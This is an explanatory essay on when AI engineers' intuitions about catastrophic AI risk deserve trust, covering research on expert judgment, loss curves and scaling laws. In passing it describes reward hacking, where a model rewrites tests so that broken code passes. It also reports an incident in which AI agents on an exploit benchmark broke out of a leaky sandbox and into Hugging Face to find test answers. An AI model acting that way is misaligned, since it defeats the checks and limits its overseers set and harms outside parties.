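# When AI engineers' intuitions about catastrophic risk can be trusted

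## What does an appeal to an AI engineer's experience claim?

An AI engineer does hands-on work building, training or testing advanced AI models. The term covers research engineers, who write and run the code behind a model, and experimental researchers, who try out new ways of training one. In recent years, people with these jobs have given their views in a public dispute about catastrophe, meaning an event in which AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some are alarmed and others are not, and both sides cite engineers' years of building AI as a reason to believe them.

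The dispute became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He warned that the industry was "gambling with our lives", a phrase Chivers (2026) used in the headline *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*. Much of the coverage assumed that people who make a technology know best what it will do, which Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticises. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, goes to the opposite extreme and claims that working in the industry makes people less reliable as commentators. Both positions treat experience as a single quantity that raises or lowers a person's credibility on every question, even though the work itself is more varied than that.

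### An engineer's working week

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its basic task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. To build one, engineers first gather text and computer code, remove duplicates, filter out spam and broken pages, and decide how much code, science and ordinary prose to include. Then they choose the model's size and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and start a training run on anything from a handful of chips to many thousands. The first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model is trained on an enormous body of text, is called pretraining.

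While the run continues, the engineer watches the loss, the model's prediction error. At every point in a text the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really did come next, and the figure on the engineer's screen is an average over many tokens:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

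Here N is the number of tokens and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to token xᵢ, given the tokens before it. The loss on a token is about 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, about 2.3 if the probability was one tenth, and zero if it was one. When training goes well, the loss curve drops steeply and then flattens out.

A spike in the loss during training can come from a bad batch of data, a learning rate that is too high or a faulty chip, and the engineer has to guess which. The usual remedy is to go back to a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved before the spike), change one thing and start again. Someone who has seen many spikes may guess well without being able to fully explain how. Psychologists call this kind of knowledge tacit knowledge.

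A model that has only been pretrained can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In fine-tuning, engineers train it further on a much smaller set of examples showing the behaviour they want, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring program or another model grades each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grade is called the reward. In a familiar failure called reward hacking, the model finds a way to score well without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a program might rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes. Engineers therefore spend a lot of time reading transcripts of what a model did.

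Evaluation means testing a model during or after training. Some evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with known answers. Others test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. Engineers run these in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model from the outside world.

Hardly anyone does all of this in one week, because large companies divide it among teams. A pretraining researcher may seldom grade a cyber evaluation, for example, and an evaluator may never launch a large training run. The work is also changing. Lambert, in *Interconnects*, a series of audio essays on AI, describes today's AI tools as "abruptly transforming engineering and research jobs", so engineers may now spend some of their time checking an AI system's work.

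### Two appeals to experience

Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (May 2026) recommended LeCun's views to counter what it called AI doomerism. It presented LeCun, a Turing Award winner who formerly led AI research at Meta, as "a scientist with over 40 years of experience in the field". LeCun said that fears of extinction are wrong and do harm, especially to teenagers who take them seriously.

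The outlet brought up the forty years, while LeCun gave reasons: AI tools are still poor at reasoning, researchers have a long history of expecting human-level machines too early, and this technological revolution is not fundamentally different from earlier ones. He came closer to appealing to experience in 2023, when he said that the people who are terrified of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work) are rarely the ones who build AI models. As a claim about numbers, this has not held up well, as the second appeal shows.

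In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* argues that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. This argument doesn't depend on how long anyone has worked in the field. The appeal to experience comes in the personal comments below the statement. Matthew Rahtz, a staff research engineer at Google, wrote that he had spent three years testing what AI models can do, and that the speed of the latest advances had still come as "a shock". He called for far better coordination so that AGI does not cause catastrophic harm.

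Coxon made a similar appeal two months later. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he opened his thread by mentioning his three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, then warned that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

When Rahtz says he is shocked by the pace of progress, he is also saying that he wrongly expected it to be slower. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google with ten years in AI, similarly wrote in her comment on the letter that progress keeps surprising her however often she updates her predictions. These statements are good evidence that AI has moved faster than some well-placed people expected. They are weaker evidence that those people can tell where it is heading, since their experience includes a run of wrong guesses.

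### A fact, an argument or a trained feel

When an engineer says "I have worked on these systems, and I believe this", they may be offering a fact that outsiders lack, an argument that anyone with the patience can check, or an intuitive judgment. Only the third draws on intuitive expertise, a trained feel for the systems that produces judgments without conscious reasoning or awareness of the cues behind them.

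An incident from July 2026 shows the difference. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises OpenAI's account. OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks about exploiting software flaws. The models used a previously unknown flaw in a piece of network software, worked their way to a machine with internet access, and concluded that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test. Until OpenAI published this, only insiders could know it first-hand, and outsiders would have had to take their word for it. Publication made it a public fact, so insiders no longer had any special authority on it.

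LeCun responded to the incident with an argument. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents did what their operators had asked and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", which made such incidents "totally preventable". A security specialist who has never trained a model can assess this by examining how the sandboxes failed, and LeCun's Turing Award has no bearing on the result. The argument may well be right about the July 2026 incident. To justify his further view that extinction is no worry at all, it would also have to hold for future sandboxes around more capable models, at companies under pressure to move fast.

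An appeal to experience can also rest on a trained feel. Suppose an engineer has spent a year reading transcripts from reinforcement learning, opens a new one, and thinks the model is gaming its score before finding the line that proves it. The engineer has no chain of steps for a colleague to inspect. Skilled people in many trades work this way, so this isn't a defect in itself, but it changes what a listener has to ask. For a private fact, the listener asks whether the witness is honest and well placed, and for an argument, the listener can ignore the speaker and check the premises. For a trained feel, the listener has to ask whether the person's practice could have produced real skill at this particular kind of judgment.

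Most public statements mix different kinds of claim. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that Coxon was in a position to speak to some of his claims, but that others lay outside his expertise. Coxon can testify to what his colleagues think. He can also report, as he did, that executives and senior researchers who speak carefully to the press express fear in private. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes similar testimony from Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic: "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If Marks is right, this tells us about opinion inside AI companies, but it is evidence of danger only if we also assume that seniority brings insight into catastrophe. Senior staff might instead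 worry more because they have spent longer among worried colleagues, or because people who worry about AI are more likely to build a career at a company that talks about the danger.

A strong feeling also doesn't count as an engineer's intuition merely because an engineer has it. In NDTV's *We Are Summoning An Alien Species*, Coxon repeated a well-known comparison between superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and an alien mind, and called the thought terrifying "even without any concrete scenario". Nothing in the comparison comes from watching a training run, and a novelist could find it just as frightening. Some people dismissed the risk without giving reasons either. When the BBC asked people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind about the September warnings, some answered "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë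 se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian account of the BBC's report. A listener can accept the terror or the laughter only by trusting the person who expressed it. Others gave reasons that an outsider can weigh. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the fear exaggerated because the warnings lacked detail and evidence, and Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that models will inevitably pursue goals that end in human deaths.

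### Judging a training run and judging a catastrophe

An engineer who sees the loss spike one morning may feel sure that the data is at fault. She can test this by restarting from an earlier checkpoint without the suspect batch, and by the afternoon she can see whether the curve is smooth. She has probably made many similar guesses before, and each time found out the result soon enough to learn from it.

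The same engineer may also predict whether an AI system that nobody has built yet will escape human control in the next ten years and kill most people. Neither she nor anyone else has seen this happen. The answer depends on what future models can do, how rival companies behave, what governments permit, and how hard it is for a capable program to cause death on that scale. If she says that catastrophe is likely, she must wait years to learn anything from the outcome, and if she is right, there may be nobody left to learn from it. If she says that it will not happen, each year without a catastrophe fits her view, but it also fits the view of someone who put the chance at one in ten.

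This difference is decisive because, according to research on expert judgment, skilled intuition depends on regular patterns and on practice with prompt feedback. Some commentators have reached a similar conclusion about the warnings more directly. Michael Vermeer studies the security risks of new technologies at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports his view that predictions of extinction are closer to prophecies than to expert forecasts, since every one of them involves "critical untestable assumptions about how events will unfold". Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* makes the same point about the percentages that employees of AI companies give for human extinction, and warns readers not to mistake "their confidence for knowledge".

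Both criticisms are directed at people who are alarmed about AI, but they apply equally to people who are certain it will not cause a catastrophe. That certainty also depends on assumptions about how events will unfold, which nobody can test today. If an engineer's feel for training runs adds nothing to a prediction of extinction, it also adds nothing to a promise of safety. The criticisms reduce only the weight that an engineer's experience adds to either claim, and the danger itself may still be large or small.

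### Engineers and practitioners

Engineers' intuitions are hard to test against evidence because most studies sample practitioners, a wider group made up of AI engineers and all kinds of academic and industrial AI researchers, including people who prove theorems about learning and people who have not trained a model in years. The engineers in a sample may have forecast well even if the sample as a whole forecast badly. A good result for the whole group would not show that hands-on work was the cause.

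Public statements blur the line further. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include Rahtz, whose job is testing models, but also Anthropic's chief executive and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They also disagree with one another. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. The number of signatures measures support for one carefully worded request, so it cannot show that a thousand engineers, each with a feel for the systems, independently sensed the same danger.

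Job titles also hide differences in experience. Coxon worked on pretraining and had more practice with data and loss curves, while Rahtz worked on evaluations and had more practice with what finished models can do. LeCun's forty years of experience are mostly as a scientist and research leader, and his eminence doesn't show how much of that time he spent running large training runs himself. A survey that reports a single average for "AI researchers" combines all these people, and nobody can separate their answers afterwards unless the surveyors asked each person what their daily work involves.

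## When is expert intuition trustworthy?

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that an intuitive judgment deserves trust if the person learned to make it in a setting with stable patterns, and had enough practice and good enough feedback to pick those patterns up. How sure the person feels is a poor guide. Kahneman and Klein came from two groups of psychologists who had seemed to disagree about intuition for decades. Klein's group watched firefighters, nurses and chess masters at work and admired how well they could judge a situation at a glance. Kahneman's group compared professionals with simple formulas and usually found that the formulas did better. After several years of working out where they disagreed, the two reported that they agreed about most of the question.

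### Two research traditions

Klein's tradition, naturalistic decision making, studies experienced people doing their real jobs, often under time pressure and with high stakes. It grew out of research on chess. Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly see the most promising moves, which mediocre players often don't consider at all. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, and so can find a good move without calculating every possibility.

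In the 1980s, Klein and two colleagues studied fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a burning building. Most commanders came up with only one option, although the researchers had expected them to compare two. A commander recognised what kind of fire it was, thought of an action that suited it, and imagined carrying it out. If the imagined action worked, he gave the order. If he saw a flaw, he tried to fix it, and he turned to another option only when he couldn't.

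Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit showed a similar skill. They could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers drew out this tacit knowledge by taking them through particular cases in detail, and produced a list of cues. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme.

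The evidence is firmer for the nurses than for the commanders, because a blood test eventually shows whether a nurse was right. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their colleagues' opinions and a history of good outcomes, and seldom have a score for how well those experts perform. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn that reputation and fluent reasoning can mislead, since an astrologer may reason consistently and eloquently about the stars without being able to predict anything. They count someone as an expert only if the person can repeatedly perform better than others.

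Researchers in Kahneman's heuristics and biases tradition, who study the errors that come from mental shortcuts (heuristics), trace their suspicion of experts to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinical psychologists and other professionals predicted outcomes such as success at college, violence or a return to crime. Simple statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes more accurately in almost every study, though they used only part of the information the professionals had.

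The highly educated political forecasters in Philip Tetlock's long study also did badly. According to Kahneman and Klein, their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, while Larrick and Feiler rate political experts as marginally better than novices. Kahneman and Klein infer that the forecasters failed because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. They ask the reader to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody can say how. The inference is plausible for history on that scale, but the forecasters' results can't prove it, because there may be a useful pattern that they hadn't found.

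### Recognition and its two conditions

Kahneman and Klein both accept Simon's definition of skilled intuition: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation brings stored information to mind, and that information supplies the answer. A small child recognises a dog this way without being able to list the features that make it a dog. The nurse who sees that an infant is ill does the same with subtler cues.

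If intuition is recognition, the first condition for trusting it is a valid environment, where the available cues have a stable relationship to later events. A burning building that is about to collapse very probably gives early signs. By contrast, public information is unlikely to reveal how a particular share will perform, because if it could, traders would already have acted on it and the price would have moved. Even thirty years of picking shares would therefore teach a trader almost nothing about which ones will do well.

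The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, which requires prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. The amount of practice needed varies greatly. Chase and Simon estimated about 10,000 hours for a chess master, but a child needs far fewer than a thousand examples to tell dogs from cats. Talent also matters, so two people with the same practice may reach different levels of skill.

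A valid environment can still be highly uncertain, as poker shows. If a certain kind of bet wins 60% of the time, a player can learn almost nothing from a single loss. After 100 such bets, the standard error of her winning rate (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, which is just small enough for her to tell the bet from a coin toss. Poker players can become skilled despite this noise because they play a great many hands. Likewise, the uncertainty of AI's future does not in itself rule out skill at forecasting it, but a skilled forecaster would need cues that predict the outcome and enough repetitions to learn them.

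### Skill in some tasks and not in others

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, explained the quarrel between the two traditions by the professions they had studied. Decision researchers had mostly looked at experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive psychologists had looked at experts in more static subjects, such as physics. Kahneman and Klein report how he sorted the professions:

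| Performance of experienced professionals | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
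| Good at some tasks and poor at others | nurses, physicians, auditors |

The professions in the first row tend to have predictable outcomes, plenty of experience, good feedback and material that doesn't change while the expert examines it. These features can serve as a checklist for predictions about AI.

Kahneman and Klein call the pattern in the last row fractionated expertise, which means real skill in some tasks of a profession and none in others. They think it is the norm. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may predict a company's commercial performance well but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced, because the share price already reflects what other analysts know. All three use the same professional knowledge in both tasks,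 and an outsider who sees them succeed at one can easily assume they are good at the other.

Klein and Kahneman worried about different ways expert intuition can fail. Klein thought of experts who do their usual task in an unfamiliar situation, such as a physician with a case that fits no known pattern. He regards the ability to notice that a case is strange as a mark of real expertise. Kahneman thought of professionals who use their knowledge for a new purpose. For example, an intelligence analyst may get ample feedback on short-term judgments about a conflict and become justifiably confident in them. The analyst remains confident when making long-term predictions, but lacks the same skill because feedback on them is late, sparse and ambiguous.

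### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a setting that produces wrong intuitions a wicked environment. He illustrates it with an early twentieth-century physician who had a reputation for sensing which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician felt patients' tongues to confirm his hunches, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and his predictions came true. Because this feedback seemed to confirm his skill every time, more practice could only have made him more confident and more dangerous.

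Most wicked environments are less dramatic. Larrick and Feiler describe managers who see how the people they hired turned out, but never learn how the candidates they rejected for lacking some quality would have done, so they can't tell whether that quality predicts success. Similarly, a shopkeeper who orders 100 coats and sells 70 knows what the demand was, but if he sells all 100, the demand could have been 101 or 200. People who learn from such records over many months come to underestimate average demand, even with training and a financial incentive to be accurate.

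*The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) distinguishes the setting in which a person learns from the setting in which they apply the lesson. An environment is kind if the information in the two settings closely matches, and wicked if it doesn't. On this account, even accurate and immediate feedback doesn't make intuition trustworthy if the two settings differ. Kahneman and Klein mention the case of a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost some of their heat shielding. A firefighter who enters it may have learned a great deal from ordinary buildings, but those buildings fail in a different way.

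### Why confidence is a poor guide

While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman used field tests and an interview to assess candidates for officer training. He felt strongly that he had come to know each candidate and could tell how that person would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He later named this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

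According to Kahneman and Klein, skilled and mistaken intuitions both come to mind quickly, without any sign of where they came from. Confidence depends largely on how consistent the information is, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat the same point can make a person very sure. The person then speaks assertively, and listeners believe them more than they should.

Many mistaken intuitions come from attribute substitution, in which a person faced with a hard question answers an easier one without noticing. Kahneman and Klein ask for a guess at the grade average of Julie, a graduating student who could read fluently at age four. Most people immediately think of a grade as impressive as her early reading, because they have judged how precocious she was and converted that judgment into a grade. If the correlation between early reading and later grades is 0.3, and Julie's reading was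 two standard deviations above average, the best linear prediction of her grades is only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above average. Similarly, someone asked how likely an AI catastrophe is may judge by how much the latest model impressed them, or by how silly its last mistake was.

Some professionals know how far to trust themselves. When weather forecasters cited by Larrick and Feiler predicted a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. In many other studies, people who said they were 90% sure were right only about 70% of the time. The forecasters got a clear result within a day and could adjust. Klein has found that structural engineers, logistics specialists and weather forecasters tend to refuse questions outside their field, perhaps because mistakes have direct consequences for them. An expert's confidence is therefore informative once the expert has a record of matching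 it to results. When there is no such record, Kahneman and Klein advise looking at the environment and at the person's history of learning in it.

### A formula for the limits of skill

The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised, makes the role of the environment precise. A researcher collects many cases and records the cues in each one, the expert's judgment, and what actually happened. The researcher then fits two linear models to the same cues. One predicts the outcome, and the other predicts what the expert will say. The lens model equation connects them:

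r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

- r_a is achievement, the correlation between the expert's judgments and the real outcomes.
- R_e is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear prediction of them from the cues.
- R_s is the expert's consistency, the correlation between the expert's judgments and the linear model of those judgments.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two models. It is high when the expert gives the cues about the same relative weight as they have in reality.
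- C is the correlation between the errors of the two models. It is positive when the expert picks up something real that both models miss, such as a cue that the researcher left out.

If C is zero, the second half of the equation disappears. In a predictable environment with R_e = 0.9, an expert with G = 0.9 and R_s = 0.9 then has an achievement of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If R_e falls to 0.2, the same expert's achievement drops to 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 0.16. Even a perfect judge, with G and R_s both equal to 1, could reach only 0.2 in that environment.

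Tacit knowledge can raise this limit through C. If the expert in the unpredictable environment also picks up on something outside the listed cues, and C is 0.3, achievement rises from 0.16 to about 0.29. R_e therefore depends on which cues are listed, and a low value may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong ones. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled lens model results from 259 task environments, in which C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. The difference fits the idea that experts use information the models miss, although the experts and novices also worked on different tasks. The 2008 journal version covers 249 environments, so its averages may differ slightly.

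Nobody can estimate R_e without observed outcomes, because the model of the environment has to be fitted to them. Karelaia and Hogarth had to leave out studies that lacked this information. Without outcomes, r_a, G and C are also unknown, and only R_s can be calculated, since it depends on the cues and the expert's answers. An expert who has judged a hundred imaginary disasters may therefore score very high on consistency, but we couldn't tell from that score whether the answers are right. R_e could still be high, because the environment may contain patterns that nobody has yet been able to test.

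### Why simple formulas often beat experts

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) updated Meehl's comparison with 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, experts were more accurate in 8, and 65 showed no real difference. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate, but they still made many mistakes even in the studies where they did better than the experts.

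People are good at finding strong, simple cues if they get enough experience and rapid feedback, so Kahneman and Klein reject the conclusion that experts are simply bad at thinking. In a low-validity environment the cues are weak, but a statistical analysis of many cases can detect cues that no individual would notice. A formula based on that analysis also gives each cue the same weight every time, whereas a person may judge the same case differently on different days.

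Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 that this inconsistency reduces accuracy. He asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments. When the clinicians and their models then judged new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. In the lens model, replacing a clinician with a model sets R_s to 1, so if C is zero, achievement rises from G·R_e·R_s to G·R_e. Karelaia and Hogarth found that judges' achievement averaged 0.55 across the environments they studied, and estimated that models of the judges would have averaged 0.64.

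Their results also give a mixed picture of low-validity environments. Models of judges outperformed the judges by the most in more predictable environments, where using the right cues consistently improves accuracy most. But in field studies, people were less consistent when the environment was less predictable (the correlation between predictability, R_e, and consistency, R_s, was 0.52), which supports Kahneman and Klein's view that weak regularities make it hard to judge consistently.

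According to Kahneman and Klein, a formula needs a trustworthy list of variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and circumstances that are unlikely to change and make it obsolete. Loan decisions meet these conditions well enough that formulas have largely replaced loan officers. If nobody has observed an outcome, there is no data for fitting a statistical formula, so distrusting an expert's intuition about that outcome is no reason to trust a number from an equation.

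### Refinements and remaining disagreements

How much people learn from practice depends partly on the kind of feedback they get. In the learning experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, achievement rose by an average of 0.18 over about 100 trials. They found no evidence that telling people only the outcomes helped, but people learned more when someone explained how the cues related to the outcome. Experts did not achieve more than novices overall, although they were more consistent once differences between tasks were taken into account. Most of these studies took place in laboratories with short training periods, so they are weak evidence about what people can learn from ten years of firefighting. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* adds that earlier reviews of this kind did not properly correct for measurement error and other flaws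 in study design, which may have biased their estimates.

Larrick and Feiler point out that people don't have to learn everything from their own mistakes. Medical students study the results of thousands of past cases before they treat anyone, and pilots practise rare emergencies in a simulator. Shared knowledge can compensate for poor personal feedback as long as the group has tested that knowledge. Doctors taught bloodletting for centuries without testing it, and financial firms widely adopted a formula for correlated risk that ignored how mortgage failures could spread.

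Experience may also matter most for moderately structured problems. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments* argues that experts have the greatest advantage over novices on these problems, because novices can also solve very clear ones and expertise helps little with very unstructured ones. In the paper's experiment, which used a moderately ill-structured problem, experts chose fewer but more informative pieces of evidence than novices and made more accurate judgments.

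Klein still puts more faith in intuition than Kahneman did. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that most corporate decisions fall short of high validity but have enough structure for an executive's intuition to be useful. He also worries that methods for preventing errors can get in the way of insight. Kahneman was especially wary of intuition about problems that are unique or nearly so, and wanted people to postpone their intuition until they had gathered as much information as possible. But even Klein said that nobody should act on a gut feeling alone. He treats it as an important piece of evidence that the person must then deliberately examine to see whether it makes sense in the case at hand.

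Deciding whether to trust an expert's intuition requires some way of telling whether the present case resembles the ones the expert learned from. *Context Matters in Expert Performance* (Robinson et al., 2022) criticizes an established approach to measuring expertise for having no theory of this. Researchers can give every expert the same controlled set of problems in a laboratory, but outside it both the problem and its surroundings may change, and a case that looks familiar may differ from earlier ones in the feature that determines the outcome.

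## Where does AI engineering offer regular patterns and fast feedback?

AI engineers get their best practice at small technical judgments, such as why a program crashed or whether a learning rate is too high, because similar problems recur and the answer comes within minutes or days. Feedback is slower and harder to interpret when engineers predict what a model will be able to do, and even more so when they predict how it will behave after its public release.

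*My Research Process*, an essay by a researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks, defines "research taste" as the intuitions and good judgment behind open-ended decisions, such as choosing a problem or telling an interesting anomaly from noise. According to the essay, people learn taste mostly from examples, so they learn fastest where results come quickly. Debugging code, designing an experiment or interpreting a plot gives feedback in minutes to days, while choosing a research problem may give none for months or years. The essay therefore recommends guessing a mentor's advice before asking for it, because the mentor's answer comes much sooner than the project's results.

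The essay's author claims a "decent hit rate" for recommendations based on intuition but offers no record of them. The author also warns that people generally feel conviction long before their intuitions are correct.

### Bugs, loss curves and learning rates

How much an engineer learns from a bug depends on whether its effects are visible. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) distinguishes crash bugs, which cause an obvious failure, from silent bugs, which have no immediate symptom. After a crash, the engineer changes a line, runs the program again and sees whether it still crashes. A silent bug may let training continue with wrong numbers, and an engineer who never notices it can't learn from it.

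Silent bugs often leave early signs where people rarely look. *torchtest2* (2026) describes an earlier tool, TrainCheck, which records how variables behave in healthy training programs and checks new runs against that record. It detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training iteration. Even a visible fault can be rare enough to ignore. *GPT-4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from an OpenAI video about training that model, describes a crash that happened once every hundred or thousand steps and was "very easy to dismiss", though the team pursued it anyway. *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary by the software vendor Weights & Biases, mentions that a rare bug involving torch.sum, a routine that adds up numbers, took extensive work to isolate.

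Loss curves are more regular. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave forecasting programs the first 20% of 682 real training runs and had them predict the rest. A score of 0 meant a forecast was no better than repeating the last observed value, and 1 meant it was perfect. On loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66, and the best curve-fitting program, which had no other information about the experiment, scored 0.62. The early shape of a loss curve therefore contains most of the information about how it will end.

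Failures were much harder to foresee. The best language models could tell a failing run from a healthy one about three times in four when only 2% of the run's budget remained before the failure. With 10% left, they did only modestly better than chance. Because these forecasters were programs, their scores reflect how much information the logs contain rather than engineers' skill. Engineers can also look at more than the loss. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) found that measurements of a model's weights and gradients (the signals that tell training how to adjust each parameter) improved early predictions in every domain it tested, though in some the gain was negligible.

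When Zhao and colleagues showed a language model the complete curves of three related runs, its error on loss curves fell by 39%. Letting models run code and search the literature added little. This fits the idea that intuition is recognition of similar cases, although a result about programs is only indirect evidence about people.

Engineers at OpenAI still had plenty of false alarms. *GPT-4.5* quotes one who was asked how often the run looked really bad and then turned out fine. The engineer answered "probably about half the time" and attributed this partly to the team being "a paranoid bunch". Each false alarm at least gave them a result to learn from.

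Engineers get the most repetition from choosing learning rates, at least in small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters, which takes less than an hour on a single chip, and tried hundreds of combinations of settings. At that size, only 7.9% of combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. Small models therefore give engineers quick practice on a harder version of the problem. The largest model in the study had only 268 million parameters, so the same may not hold for the biggest commercial models.

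### How scaling laws predict loss

The strongest regularity in AI engineering connects a model's final loss to its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training it. Engineers call this a scaling law, and a common form is:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the compute and L(C) is the final loss. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as compute grows. The coefficient a scales the part of the loss that more compute can reduce, and c is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how much compute engineers add because text is never completely predictable.

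Suppose three runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and end with losses of 3.000, 2.589 and 2.262. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.411, and the second lowered it by 0.327, or 0.794 times as much. If each further tenfold increase brings 0.794 times the previous drop, the next two drops will be 0.260 and 0.206. A run with 10,000 units should then end at 2.262 − 0.260 − 0.206 = 1.796. These invented numbers follow L(C) = 2C^(−0.1) + 1, where C is compute, and 0.794 is 10^(−0.1).

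Suppose the engineer tuned the third run badly and it ended at 2.280. The same calculation then predicts 1.873 for the large run, so an error of 0.018 in a small run becomes an error of 0.077 in the forecast. Real forecasts use more runs, which reduces this problem, but Lourie and colleagues also found that extrapolating a loss compounds small errors.

Many published laws leave out c. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) put the exponent at about −0.05. A survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found about the same value in nearly every study that left out c. With that exponent, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

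OpenAI used the version of the law with c to forecast GPT-4's loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI's engineers fitted the law to the final losses of smaller models trained in the same way, using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began and used none of its partial results. OpenAI reported that the forecast was highly accurate but gave no figure for the error, and this was a single success that the company chose to publish.

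This forecast required no intuition about large models. The task met the conditions under which Kahneman and Klein expect a formula to do well. An engineer's skill still matters in preparing the small runs. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they could see no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

Researchers have also drawn the wrong lesson from small runs. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* concluded that the best model size grows with compute to the power of 0.71, so 100 times the compute calls for a model about 26 times larger. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, which makes the model only 10 times larger and leaves more of the compute for data. According to Lourie and colleagues, the first rule led engineers to train early language models too little.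 Researchers later traced the disagreement to choices such as how the engineers tuned their small models and counted their parameters.

### Why capabilities are less regular than loss

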